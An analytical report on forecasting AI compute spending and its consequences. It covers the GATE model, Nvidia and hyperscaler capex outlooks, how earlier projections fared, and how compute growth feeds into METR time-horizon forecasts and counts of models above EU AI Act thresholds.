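Spending projections usually start from past growth. Epoch AI's GATE model instead calculates how much the world should invest. *GATE* (2025), the paper describing the model, divides it into three linked parts. Investment in chips, factories and research increases the available compute. More compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks people do at work. Automation then raises economic output, part of which pays for more investment.

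An imaginary planner chooses the investment path that gives people the most consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The planner keeps investing until another dollar would add no more to the value of future consumption than it takes from consumption today. Adjustment costs limit the speed of investment, because doubling the number of chip factories in one year costs more than doubling it over five.

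With the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of the world's output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating all of their work six months sooner could be worth up to $25 trillion. The planner therefore spends heavily to save a little time, even with adjustment costs.

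Potlogea and Ho tried to make the result more realistic. They first assumed that AI companies receive only some of the benefits of their research, which hardly changed the figure for 2025. They then also assumed that investors see a 50% chance that AI could eventually automate all tasks and a 50% chance that it could only ever automate 30% of them. This lowered investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still nearly 40 times what the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

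No industry could have absorbed $25 trillion. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 660 gigawatts of AI data centres, when the world had only tens of gigawatts. GATE also predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why real investors spend less, including possible regulation, the unknown cost of robots and conformism, but couldn't identify the main one.

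The GATE paper takes the gap between modelled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepts that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because GATE leaves out competition between companies and assumes that enough compute will automate any task. Its projected investment depends on that assumption, so it is little use for predicting when a threshold will be reached. The model does show how spending could rise above every fitted trend if investors became convinced that full automation was close.

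### Nvidia's outlook

Nvidia knows more about the near future of chip sales than outside forecasters do, because its customers order well in advance. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had $500 billion in orders for AI chips through 2026. In March 2026 he said he expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. Because that $1 trillion is a total for several years, it doesn't directly show when sales will reach $1 trillion a year.

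Together, the two statements suggest about $500 billion for 2027 alone. Nvidia later raised its outlook, in November, for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028) to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

Turning that percentage into dollars requires an estimate of revenue for the current fiscal year. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, up 20% from the previous quarter, and a forecast of $130 billion for the next. If revenue grew at a similar rate between the first and second quarters, the year's total would be about $420 billion, and 75% growth would bring the following year's to roughly $740 billion. Data centres account for about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so their revenue over the two fiscal years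 would total about $1.1 trillion. Huang's figure would then be too low even without counting the Blackwell chips sold in 2025. Another 35% growth would bring Nvidia's annual revenue to $1 trillion in fiscal 2029.

Nvidia benefits from a high forecast, which encourages suppliers to expand and supports the share price. But missing a forecast disappoints investors, so its managers also have a reason to forecast less than they expect. Recent plans by AI companies and their suppliers have tended to be too low. Amazon, for example, announced capex of about $100 billion for 2025 and spent nearly $135 billion.

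Contracts are stronger evidence than statements. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia expects product costs to be 28–29% of revenue next quarter. If that ratio holds and the commitments all pay for products, they would support about $1.4 trillion in sales. The commitments may run for several years, so they make large sales likely but don't show exactly when those sales will happen.

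Nvidia knows what its customers have ordered, but not whether they will earn enough to keep ordering. They may also postpone deliveries or switch to Google's chips. Nvidia's outlook for the next quarter assumes no sales of data centre computing hardware to China, so a change in American or Chinese policy could raise it.

### Analysts' consensus

In Vanguard's chart, analysts' average forecast for hyperscaler capex is about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Forecast growth is about 42% in 2027 and almost zero after that. The fall in 2029 and rise in 2030 probably reflect rounding, or different analysts contributing to different years, since few publish forecasts so far ahead.

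Analysts build these figures company by company, from what managers tell them and models of each company's income. Managers usually discuss only the next year or so. Beyond that, an analyst who projected another 70% increase would have to explain where the money was coming from, while one who projected flat spending would have little to explain. The flat years may therefore reflect a lack of information more than a belief that spending will stop growing. The near-term forecasts have not been reliable either, since the consensus for 2026 rose by half between January and July.

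The consensus still deserves some weight because it reflects the companies' ability to pay, which a line fitted to capex does not. It is also not especially pessimistic, as $1.1 trillion is more than twice the spending needed to replace worn-out equipment from 2027 onwards in Wachter and Wachter's model.

Nvidia's outlook and the consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2027 can both be right. Nvidia's latest sales to the five hyperscalers were about 26% of their capex. At the same share, capex of $1.1 trillion would bring Nvidia about $290 billion. Its outlook implies roughly $690 billion from data centres, which leaves $400 billion to come from other customers. These customers are already buying at a rate of $190 billion a year, and their purchases almost tripled in the past year. If those purchases don't keep growing quickly, either Nvidia's outlook is too high or hyperscaler capex will beat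 the consensus.

The market research firm IDC expects worldwide investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. That would be growth of about 33% a year. Dean's forecast reaches the same level two years earlier because it starts higher, at $400 billion, and grows faster, at 58% a year.

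### Growth implied by a share price

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future cash, so its price implies a forecast of that cash. Investors can recover the forecast with a reverse discounted cash flow calculation, in which they start with the company's market value and solve for the growth that would justify it. This reverses the usual method of estimating a company's value from its expected cash flows.

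Let *C* be this year's cash flow, *g* its growth over the next *N* years, *h* its slower growth after that, and *r* the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand. The company's value *V* satisfies

*V*/*C* = *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ᴺ + *q*ᴺ(1 + *h*)/(*r* − *h*), where *q* = (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)

The last term is the value of everything after year *N*. Suppose a company is worth 25 times its yearly cash flow and long-run growth is 3%.

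| Discount rate | Years of fast growth | Implied growth per year | Cash flow after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 16% | 2.1x |
| 13% | 5 | 26% | 3.2x |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 1.6x |
| 13% | 10 | 16% | 2.1x |

The same share price can be consistent with growth of 10% or 26% a year, depending on two assumptions that nobody can observe directly. At discount rates of 10–13%, Nvidia's share price in 2025 implied that its cash flow would grow 15–28% a year through 2029. Its revenue has since doubled in a year. Investors may still have been right about Nvidia's total future cash, because a short boom and slower, longer-lasting growth can justify the same price.

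A forecaster interested in hardware then has to convert cash into a number of chips sold. Nvidia keeps about 56% of its revenue as profit. If competition halved that margin, Nvidia would need twice the revenue to earn the same cash. If its market share also halved, total chip sales would have to be four times as large, which is equivalent to six years of growth at 26% a year. Falling chip prices add more uncertainty, and Nvidia's 2025 share price was consistent with worldwide production of between 15 million and 250 million AI chips a year by 2030.

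The share price also averages over very different futures. Investors might think AI will probably disappoint but has a small chance of making Nvidia immensely profitable. The growth rate implied by the price would then lie between the rates in those two outcomes.

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a stronger incentive to forecast accurately than analysts or chief executives do, and share prices respond to news within minutes. A sharp fall in Nvidia's share price can therefore be an early sign that investors expect lower sales. It can also mean that they expect lower profit margins or demand a higher return, so a forecaster should look for the reason before changing any projected dates.

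## How earlier projections turned out

Several published projections can now be checked against later figures. One was far too fast, several were too slow, and one has been close. Misses usually come from a wrong growth rate, but checking this takes care because the later figures often cover different companies or costs.

### A training run as expensive as the US economy

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser extended a trend that OpenAI researchers had published in 2018. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown about 11.5x a year. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of this computing from what Google charged to rent its TPUs, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second). Assuming that price stayed constant, they projected that training the largest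 model would cost more than $450 million at the end of 2021, and would later exceed a series of famous budgets.

| Cost of training the largest model exceeds | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
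| US GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser used these dates to argue that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest, because nobody would spend a year of US economic output on training one model. They suspected that it had already broken. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, compared with 20,000 on the trend line.

Their other assumptions hardly affected the date. If computing power per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. They also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten, the formula for level errors shows that, with growth of 11.5x a year, this would happen slightly less than a year later.

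xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The trend line had reached that level in September 2022, and by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, it was more than 900 times higher.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion and assumes that training uses about 40% of a system's rated speed. At that speed, Colossus would need about ten weeks for such a run. If the hardware lasts four years, ten weeks of use would cost roughly $350 million, before electricity and buildings. Newer models may well have cost more, but OpenAI's projected bill for all its research and training compute in 2026 was $32 billion, about a thousandth of US GDP.

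The growth rate caused most of the error. The line also started too high, at 5.5 times the computing power GPT-3 used, but at 11.5x growth a year that accounts for only eight months of the error. The rate came from years when training was almost free. GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much computing power as the well-known image recognition model of 2012, so at the brief's prices the 2012 model would have cost about $3 to train. A budget that small can grow tenfold a year for quite a while before the expense becomes hard to justify.

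Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but less accurate in expecting progress to rely far less on adding compute. Training compute for leading language models kept growing about 5x a year, faster than even Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected later in 2022.

The newer trend would also lead to absurd costs if it continued, but later than the older one. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a realistic cost for GPT-3. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 5x a year from there and the price of compute stayed constant, the run's cost would pass US GDP in 2030, or in about 2032 if chips became 30% more cost-effective every year.

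### Dell'Oro's trillion dollars

Dell'Oro, the market research firm with the widest count of data centre spending, made the opposite error. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) gives its forecast from that February, which Data Center Dynamics reports was based on growth of 21% a year. In August, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025) kept that rate and put the 2029 total at $1.2 trillion. By early 2026, according to Fibre Systems, the firm expected spending to approach $1 trillion that year, three years earlier than it had forecast about a year before.

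The error in Dell'Oro's August forecast came entirely from the growth rate, not the starting level. Spending rose 57% in 2025, to $726 billion, so it must have been about $462 billion in 2024. Growth of 21% a year from that level gives $990 billion in 2028 and $1.2 trillion in 2029, which is the August forecast. Actual spending in 2025 was 30% above this 21% path. If spending grows 50% in 2026, the least that Dell'Oro now expects, it will be 61% above the path.

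A forecast of 21% annual growth did not look low at the time. Network World reports that the 57% rise was the fastest since Dell'Oro began keeping these figures in 2014, so the firm had little reason in its own data to expect it. RCR Wireless' *DC capex to rise 21% annually through 2029* mentions that the August forecast also allowed for a possible slowdown in 2026.

Forecasts for the end of the decade have changed even more. The growth rates for the two 2030 forecasts below use the $726 billion spent in 2025 as their base.

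| Forecast made | Projected worldwide data centre capex | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | over $1 trillion in 2029 | 21% |
| August 2025 | $1.2 trillion in 2029 | 21% |
| Early 2026 | $1.7 trillion in 2030 | 19% |
| August 2026 | over $3 trillion in 2030 | 33% |

Until the summer of 2026, Dell'Oro kept raising the level of spending it projected but left the growth rate at about 20%. The firm's earlier forecast, *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* (2024), projected a similar rate through 2028 and quoted its analyst Baron Fung as saying that AI could bring more than a trillion dollars of infrastructure spending over five years. By the previous section's rough worldwide estimate, AI spending reached that total in about two years.

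Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) attributes the latest revision to higher spending plans at the hyperscalers, more expected power capacity and higher commodity costs. Memory and storage prices had already helped raise the 2026 outlook in June (Dell'Oro Group, 2026). The August forecast also adds a category for AI developers and specialised AI cloud companies. If earlier forecasts left out some of their spending, the old and new totals are not quite comparable.

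Even the new forecast has growth slowing sharply. Fung says the four largest US hyperscalers could make up about half of the 2030 total, or $1.5 trillion. Fitzgerald expects the same four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, so their growth would have to slow to roughly 14% a year from 2027 to 2030. That may happen, but the firm's earlier forecasts also had growth slowing to a moderate rate, and growth sped up instead.

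### Forecasts for the next year

One-year forecasts were also too low, but by less. In November 2025 the credit research firm CreditSights expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $602 billion in 2026, up 36% from 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion, 29% above the CreditSights forecast.

The forecast implied that growth would halve. Two months earlier, Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) had reported that capex at twenty large operators was 72% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than a year before. Capex over the latest four quarters was also 72% higher than over the previous four, so the rise did not come from one unusual quarter. In Vanguard's series, growth instead rose from 73% in 2025 to 87% in 2026.

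Steady growth of 21% a year would have taken worldwide data centre capex to $559 billion in 2025, $167 billion less than the actual total. Most of the difference came from the largest buyers. Data centre capex at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 76% that year, according to Network World. In August 2025, Dell'Oro forecast that hyperscalers would account for half of the $1.2 trillion in 2029, or $600 billion. Those four companies alone will spend more than that in 2026, even excluding Amazon's spending on warehouses and trucks.

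The companies knew their own plans and still guessed too low. Fitzgerald tracks their guidance for 2026:

| Capex guidance for 2026, $ billion | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The total rose by about 14% in nine months. Microsoft cut $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, and without that cut the total would have risen slightly more. The hyperscalers' managers, like Nvidia's, have a reason to give low initial forecasts. Higher component prices will also have raised the cost of some purchases the hyperscalers had already planned.

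### Seventy per cent a year

Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capex would reach $770 billion in 2026 by extending its trend of 70% annual growth since the second quarter of 2023. It counted capex as cash purchases plus new finance leases. Epoch AI noted that companies and analysts expected slower growth.

No published total for 2026 matches that definition exactly, but two come close. Fitzgerald also counts finance leases and puts spending by the four companies other than Oracle at more than $515 billion for the first nine months, with $720–740 billion expected for the year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives more than $720 billion for the four. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, about the same as the 2.9-fold increase that two years of 70% growth would produce.

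Fitzgerald's nine-month total covers four companies and excludes Oracle. Ehsan's total for the same period, which includes Oracle, is $556.9 billion, about $42 billion higher. That suggests about $55 billion for Oracle over the full year, although the two sources may treat leases differently. The full-year total for all five companies would be $775–795 billion.

The true figure could be higher because Amazon's guidance of $220 billion covers only cash purchases. Including finance leases, Amazon had spent about $178 billion by the end of September, $79 billion of it in the third quarter. Another quarter like that would bring Amazon to $257 billion and the five companies to about $820 billion. Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion looks 1% to 6% too low, but it was closer than the companies' January guidance, which totals about $695 billion with the same allowance for Oracle.

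The small error may come mostly from the projection's starting value. Epoch AI put 2025 spending at nearly $500 billion, and a 70% increase would bring it to over $800 billion. The projection probably started instead from the fitted line, which was below actual spending by the end of 2025. Either starting value would have given a good forecast, as expected over such a short period.

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that spending was on track. Spending has kept to the trend even though the companies' own cash no longer covers it. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds. A projection that capped capex at cash flow would have shown a slowdown in the second half of 2026, which has not happened so far.

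Epoch AI's January estimate of growth in chip sales, 3.3x a year, has been less accurate than the capex projection. Including the 2023 surge in the chip data made the chip projection less accurate, while starting the capex fit after the dip in spending before that surge made the capex projection more accurate.

### Extending one supercomputer to 2030

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. Each year, the number of chips grew 1.6x, hardware cost 1.9x and power 2.0x.

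Pilz and colleagues applied these rates to Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, which had 200,000 chips. They projected that by June 2030 the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. Their figures for June 2026 can already be checked. The largest site Epoch AI knew of in March 2026 was one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at a total cost of $35 billion. Pilz and colleagues exclude the cost of buildings, which they estimate at about $10 billion per gigawatt, so the comparable figure is roughly $24 billion.

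| | Projected, June 2026 | New Carlisle, March 2026 | Projected, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, H100e | 500,000 | 690,000 | 1 million |
| Power | 0.6 GW | 1.1 GW | 1 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24 billion | $25 billion |

Cost and power were more than a year ahead of the projection. Computing capacity was ahead by less, and at the end of May a Meta site set a new record of 760,000 H100e. The projection converts chips to H100e at 16-bit precision, while Epoch AI's site data uses 8-bit, but this makes little difference for chips that run twice as fast at 8-bit, as the H100 does. Chip counts have stayed closer to the trend. The OpenAI site in Abilene was due to have about 400,000 Blackwell chips in November 2026, when the projection implies between 365,000 and 440,000.

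Two choices explain most of the gap in capacity. First, the projected 500,000 is Colossus's capacity multiplied by one year's growth, but March 2025 to June 2026 is fifteen months. At 2.5x a year, fifteen months of growth gives 630,000. Second, the 2.5x rate was fitted to company, government and university systems together. Company systems had grown 2.7x a year, compared with only 1.9x for the others, and fifteen months at 2.7x a year gives 690,000. Pilz and colleagues note that company-only rates would produce higher projections, and those rates were the better guide because companies now own all the largest systems.

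Growth since then looks faster still. Epoch AI measured 3.3x a year for record data centres, but this estimate is based on about ten record holders, each with an uncertain size and opening date. When the researchers varied both at random in 1,000 simulations, 90% of the results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x, a range that includes the older estimate of 2.5x. The rate is lower when measured from a later starting point, with the record growing 2.8x a year from February 2025, when Colossus reached 200,000 chips, to May 2026.

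Epoch AI expects no site much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects two much larger sites, the second being Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Growth from Colossus to Hyperion would again be 2.8x a year. If Hyperion opens on time, a projection from Colossus at the company-only rate of 2.7x a year will have been only 10% too low after almost three years. A forecaster who checked that projection shortly before the two larger sites opened could easily conclude that the trend had ended.

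### Short and long horizons

The accurate projections covered short periods. Epoch AI's $770 billion projection was for the year already under way, and the AI 2027 forecast of total computing capacity was 10% too low after about nine months. Longer projections have done worse, but they came from different people using different methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the longer period and how much to the forecasters' skill.

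Comparing Dell'Oro's forecasts only with each other rules out differences between forecasters. Between January and August 2026, Dell'Oro raised its forecast for 2026 from nearly $1 trillion to somewhat more than $1 trillion, and its forecast for 2030 by more than three quarters. If spending outgrows a forecast by 30% a year, as it outgrew Dell'Oro's in 2025, it will be 30% above the forecast after one year and almost four times the forecast after five.

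These cases support only a weak general lesson. Dell'Oro, CreditSights, Amazon's managers and Pilz and colleagues all forecast too low for the same reason: spending on AI grew faster in 2025 and 2026 than almost anyone had planned for. Their errors are therefore closer to one observation than to four. If investors had lost interest in 2026, the same forecasts would look prudent and Epoch AI's trend would look too high. Projections also attract more attention when they turn out very right or very wrong, so the famous ones are a poor sample. And the most interesting dates, such as the early 2030s for a trillion dollars' worth of compute at OpenAI, can't be tested for years.

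One way to avoid this selection is to apply a fixed rule to every year of a series. The rule here is the simplest exponential, which assumes that the latest year's growth factor in Vanguard's capex figures continues. The table shows how far these projections were above or below actual spending.

| Year projected | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +11% | – | – |
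| 2023 | +25% | +55% | – |
| 2024 | −38% | −3% | +34% |
| 2025 | −9% | −65% | −32% |
| 2026 | −8% | −24% | −82% |

The average miss, ignoring its direction, is 18% one year ahead, 37% two years ahead and 49% three years ahead. The rule's projection for 2026 was 8% too low, compared with about 23% for CreditSights. For 2024, the rule projected a small fall because spending had dipped by 3% in 2023, but spending rose 56%.

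The four largest errors in the table all involve 2023, either as the year projected or as the last year of data. Without the 2023 dip, the rule would look much more accurate at every projection distance. The seven annual figures contain only one real change of direction, which is too few to estimate how often such changes happen. A projection to 2030 depends heavily on whether another one happens before then.

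## How compute growth feeds into other AI forecasts

Forecasters also use compute growth to predict what AI will be able to do and how many AI models a law will cover. An error in projected compute carries over into those forecasts, though its size can change. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's compute plans to estimate when AI will reach certain capabilities. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses growth in total compute to estimate how many models will be covered by a law.

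### From compute to time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human completion time and finds where it crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

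Whitfill and colleagues start from two stylised facts, meaning simplified summaries of the data:

1. Time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months.
2. R&D compute, used for training and experiments, also grew at a constant rate.

Their model links the two in two steps. First, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. Second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on *E*, the compute spent on experiments:

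growth of *A* = constant × *E*ᵐ / *A*ⁿ

More experiments speed up progress, while past improvements can make new ones harder to find. *A* grows at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, in which case the growth rate of *A* is *m*/*n* times that of *E*.

Let *ε* be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total R&D compute *R*, then

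growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *m*/*n*) × growth of *R*

Since *Y* and *R* both grew at constant rates, *ε* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth. Growth here is measured on a log scale, so halving compute growth would double the doubling time of horizons from seven months to fourteen.

### OpenAI's budget and the delays

To measure *R*, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They had to make some guesses about OpenAI's chips, their prices and how fully the company used them to convert dollars into calculations.

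They then compared two scenarios. In one, compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In the other, it follows OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections through 2030, then keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030. The second, slower path delays a one-week horizon by about two years, a one-month horizon by about four (from 2029 to 2033), and a one-month horizon at 80% success by seven.

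Harder milestones slip further because more of the remaining growth happens at the slower rate. If growth falls from *g* to *g*′ at time *τ*, a milestone due at a later time *T* on the old trend is late by

(*T* − *τ*) × (*g*/*g*′ − 1)

If compute growth fell to a third of its previous rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due in mid-2028 would be one year late, and one due in mid-2029 would be three years late.

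Each horizon in this model corresponds to a level of R&D compute, so its date is a crossing date like any other. By early 2026, OpenAI's projections implied about $110 billion of R&D compute spending in 2030, up from about $50 billion in the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used. If compute grew 1.5x a year after 2030 under either plan, the higher spending would bring later milestones forward by about two years, removing about half of the four-year delay.

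### Whether compute drives the trend

Exponential growth in two quantities over the same years doesn't prove that one causes the other. For example, OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year, and horizons have grown 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could use this ratio to conclude, without justification, that halving staff growth would halve horizon growth.

A better test varies compute while holding the algorithms fixed. Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by much the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size and training data raised this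 to 95%. The estimated *ε* is 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This test supports only the first step of the model. There is no comparable test of the second step, in which experimental compute alone sets the pace of algorithmic progress. By estimates the paper cites, that step accounts for almost half of horizon growth. If algorithms instead kept improving at their past pace, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by only about a quarter. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth alone cut horizon growth by about 45%, close to the original result.

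The benefit of extra compute also seemed to shrink among the largest models. A curve that allows for this fits the data slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation, but it increases the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Curves that fit almost equally well can therefore give delays that differ several-fold.

### Time horizons in 2026

Newer measurements cast doubt on the first stylised fact. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times on its original tasks with those on a revised, larger set.

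| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6x a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17x. Part of the recent speed may come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so a modest improvement can move a model's horizon from one end of that range to the other. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in 2025.

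In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the old trend pointed to a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. A month of work, about 160 hours, is less than four doublings from 12 hours. A one-month horizon would arrive in early 2028 at the old pace, or in early 2027 at the pace since 2024. Under OpenAI's September 2025 plan, compute growth would slow only from about 2028, so the slowdown would hardly delay this milestone.

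However, the starting level is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. METR could not confirm a one-month horizon with this set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equal to about eight months of growth at the old pace.

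Results on everyday work can also differ greatly from results on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside AI companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or three years at the old pace.

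The model's second step faces a more direct challenge from METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

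Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that compute growth did not speed up over the same period. If experimental compute alone determined the pace of progress, extra research labour from AI should have made little difference. Davidson concludes that the strongest version of the compute bottleneck argument is wrong, but that compute could still hold progress back later. Whitfill and colleagues had themselves restricted their model to the period before AI starts to speed up its own development.

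In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments with later additions, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. If this was a one-off gain, horizons could return to growing in line with compute. Either way, progress sped up without faster compute growth, which the model does not allow for. Its delays are best read as what would happen if compute became the main constraint again.

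### Counting models above a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. About 30 publicly available models exceeded that level in April 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval), with a median of 165. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with four steps:

1. Total compute used for AI grows by about 4.1x a year.
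2. Developers use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of the training compute, the next tenfold size band takes about 9%, and so on. The simulation adds models of random size to each band until its compute is used up.

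The 4.1x is a weighted average of two growth rates. Training compute in Epoch AI's list of notable models grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, and Romeo Dean forecast 3.4x for AI 2027. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which they describe as a subjective choice.

They may also have misapplied Dean's 3.4x, which was for the leading company. The figure for the whole world was only about 2.2x. The actual stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, so 4.1x looks high for the total.

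### Fixed and relative thresholds

Each size band in the simulation gets about ten times as much compute as the one below, and its models are about ten times as large. Every band therefore contains roughly the same number of models, *N*. If the largest model of the year uses *M* operations, the number of new models above a threshold *X* is about

*N* × log₁₀(*M*/*X*)

If the threshold is fixed and compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, *M*/*X* rises and each year brings *N* × log₁₀ *g* more new models than the year before, or about nine more if *N* is 15 and *g* is 4.1. Kumar and Manning's median count of models above 10²⁵ follows this pattern closely, rising by 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

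A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest. *M*/*X* would then always be 10, so the formula would no longer depend on the growth rate. The median forecast under this rule is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

Kumar and Manning also repeated the forecast with different weights on the historical growth rate. These are the median counts for the end of 2028:

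| Weight on 6.3x | Average growth | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7x | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 25% | 4.1x | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 33% | 4.4x | 178 | 87 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.9x | 195 | 101 | 41 |

The number of models above 10²⁵ is 30% higher at the highest growth rate than at the lowest, while the number above 10²⁷ is nearly three times as high. The largest models pass the lower threshold early in every case, but the growth rate determines how soon they reach the higher one.

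A relative threshold removes most of the effect of compute growth, but the number of models it captures is still hard to predict. The 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models, a fivefold range, compared with a threefold range for the fixed threshold of 10²⁵. Much of this uncertainty comes from the largest model's share of training compute. A share of 5% allows about 56 models in each size band, while a share of 50% allows about five.

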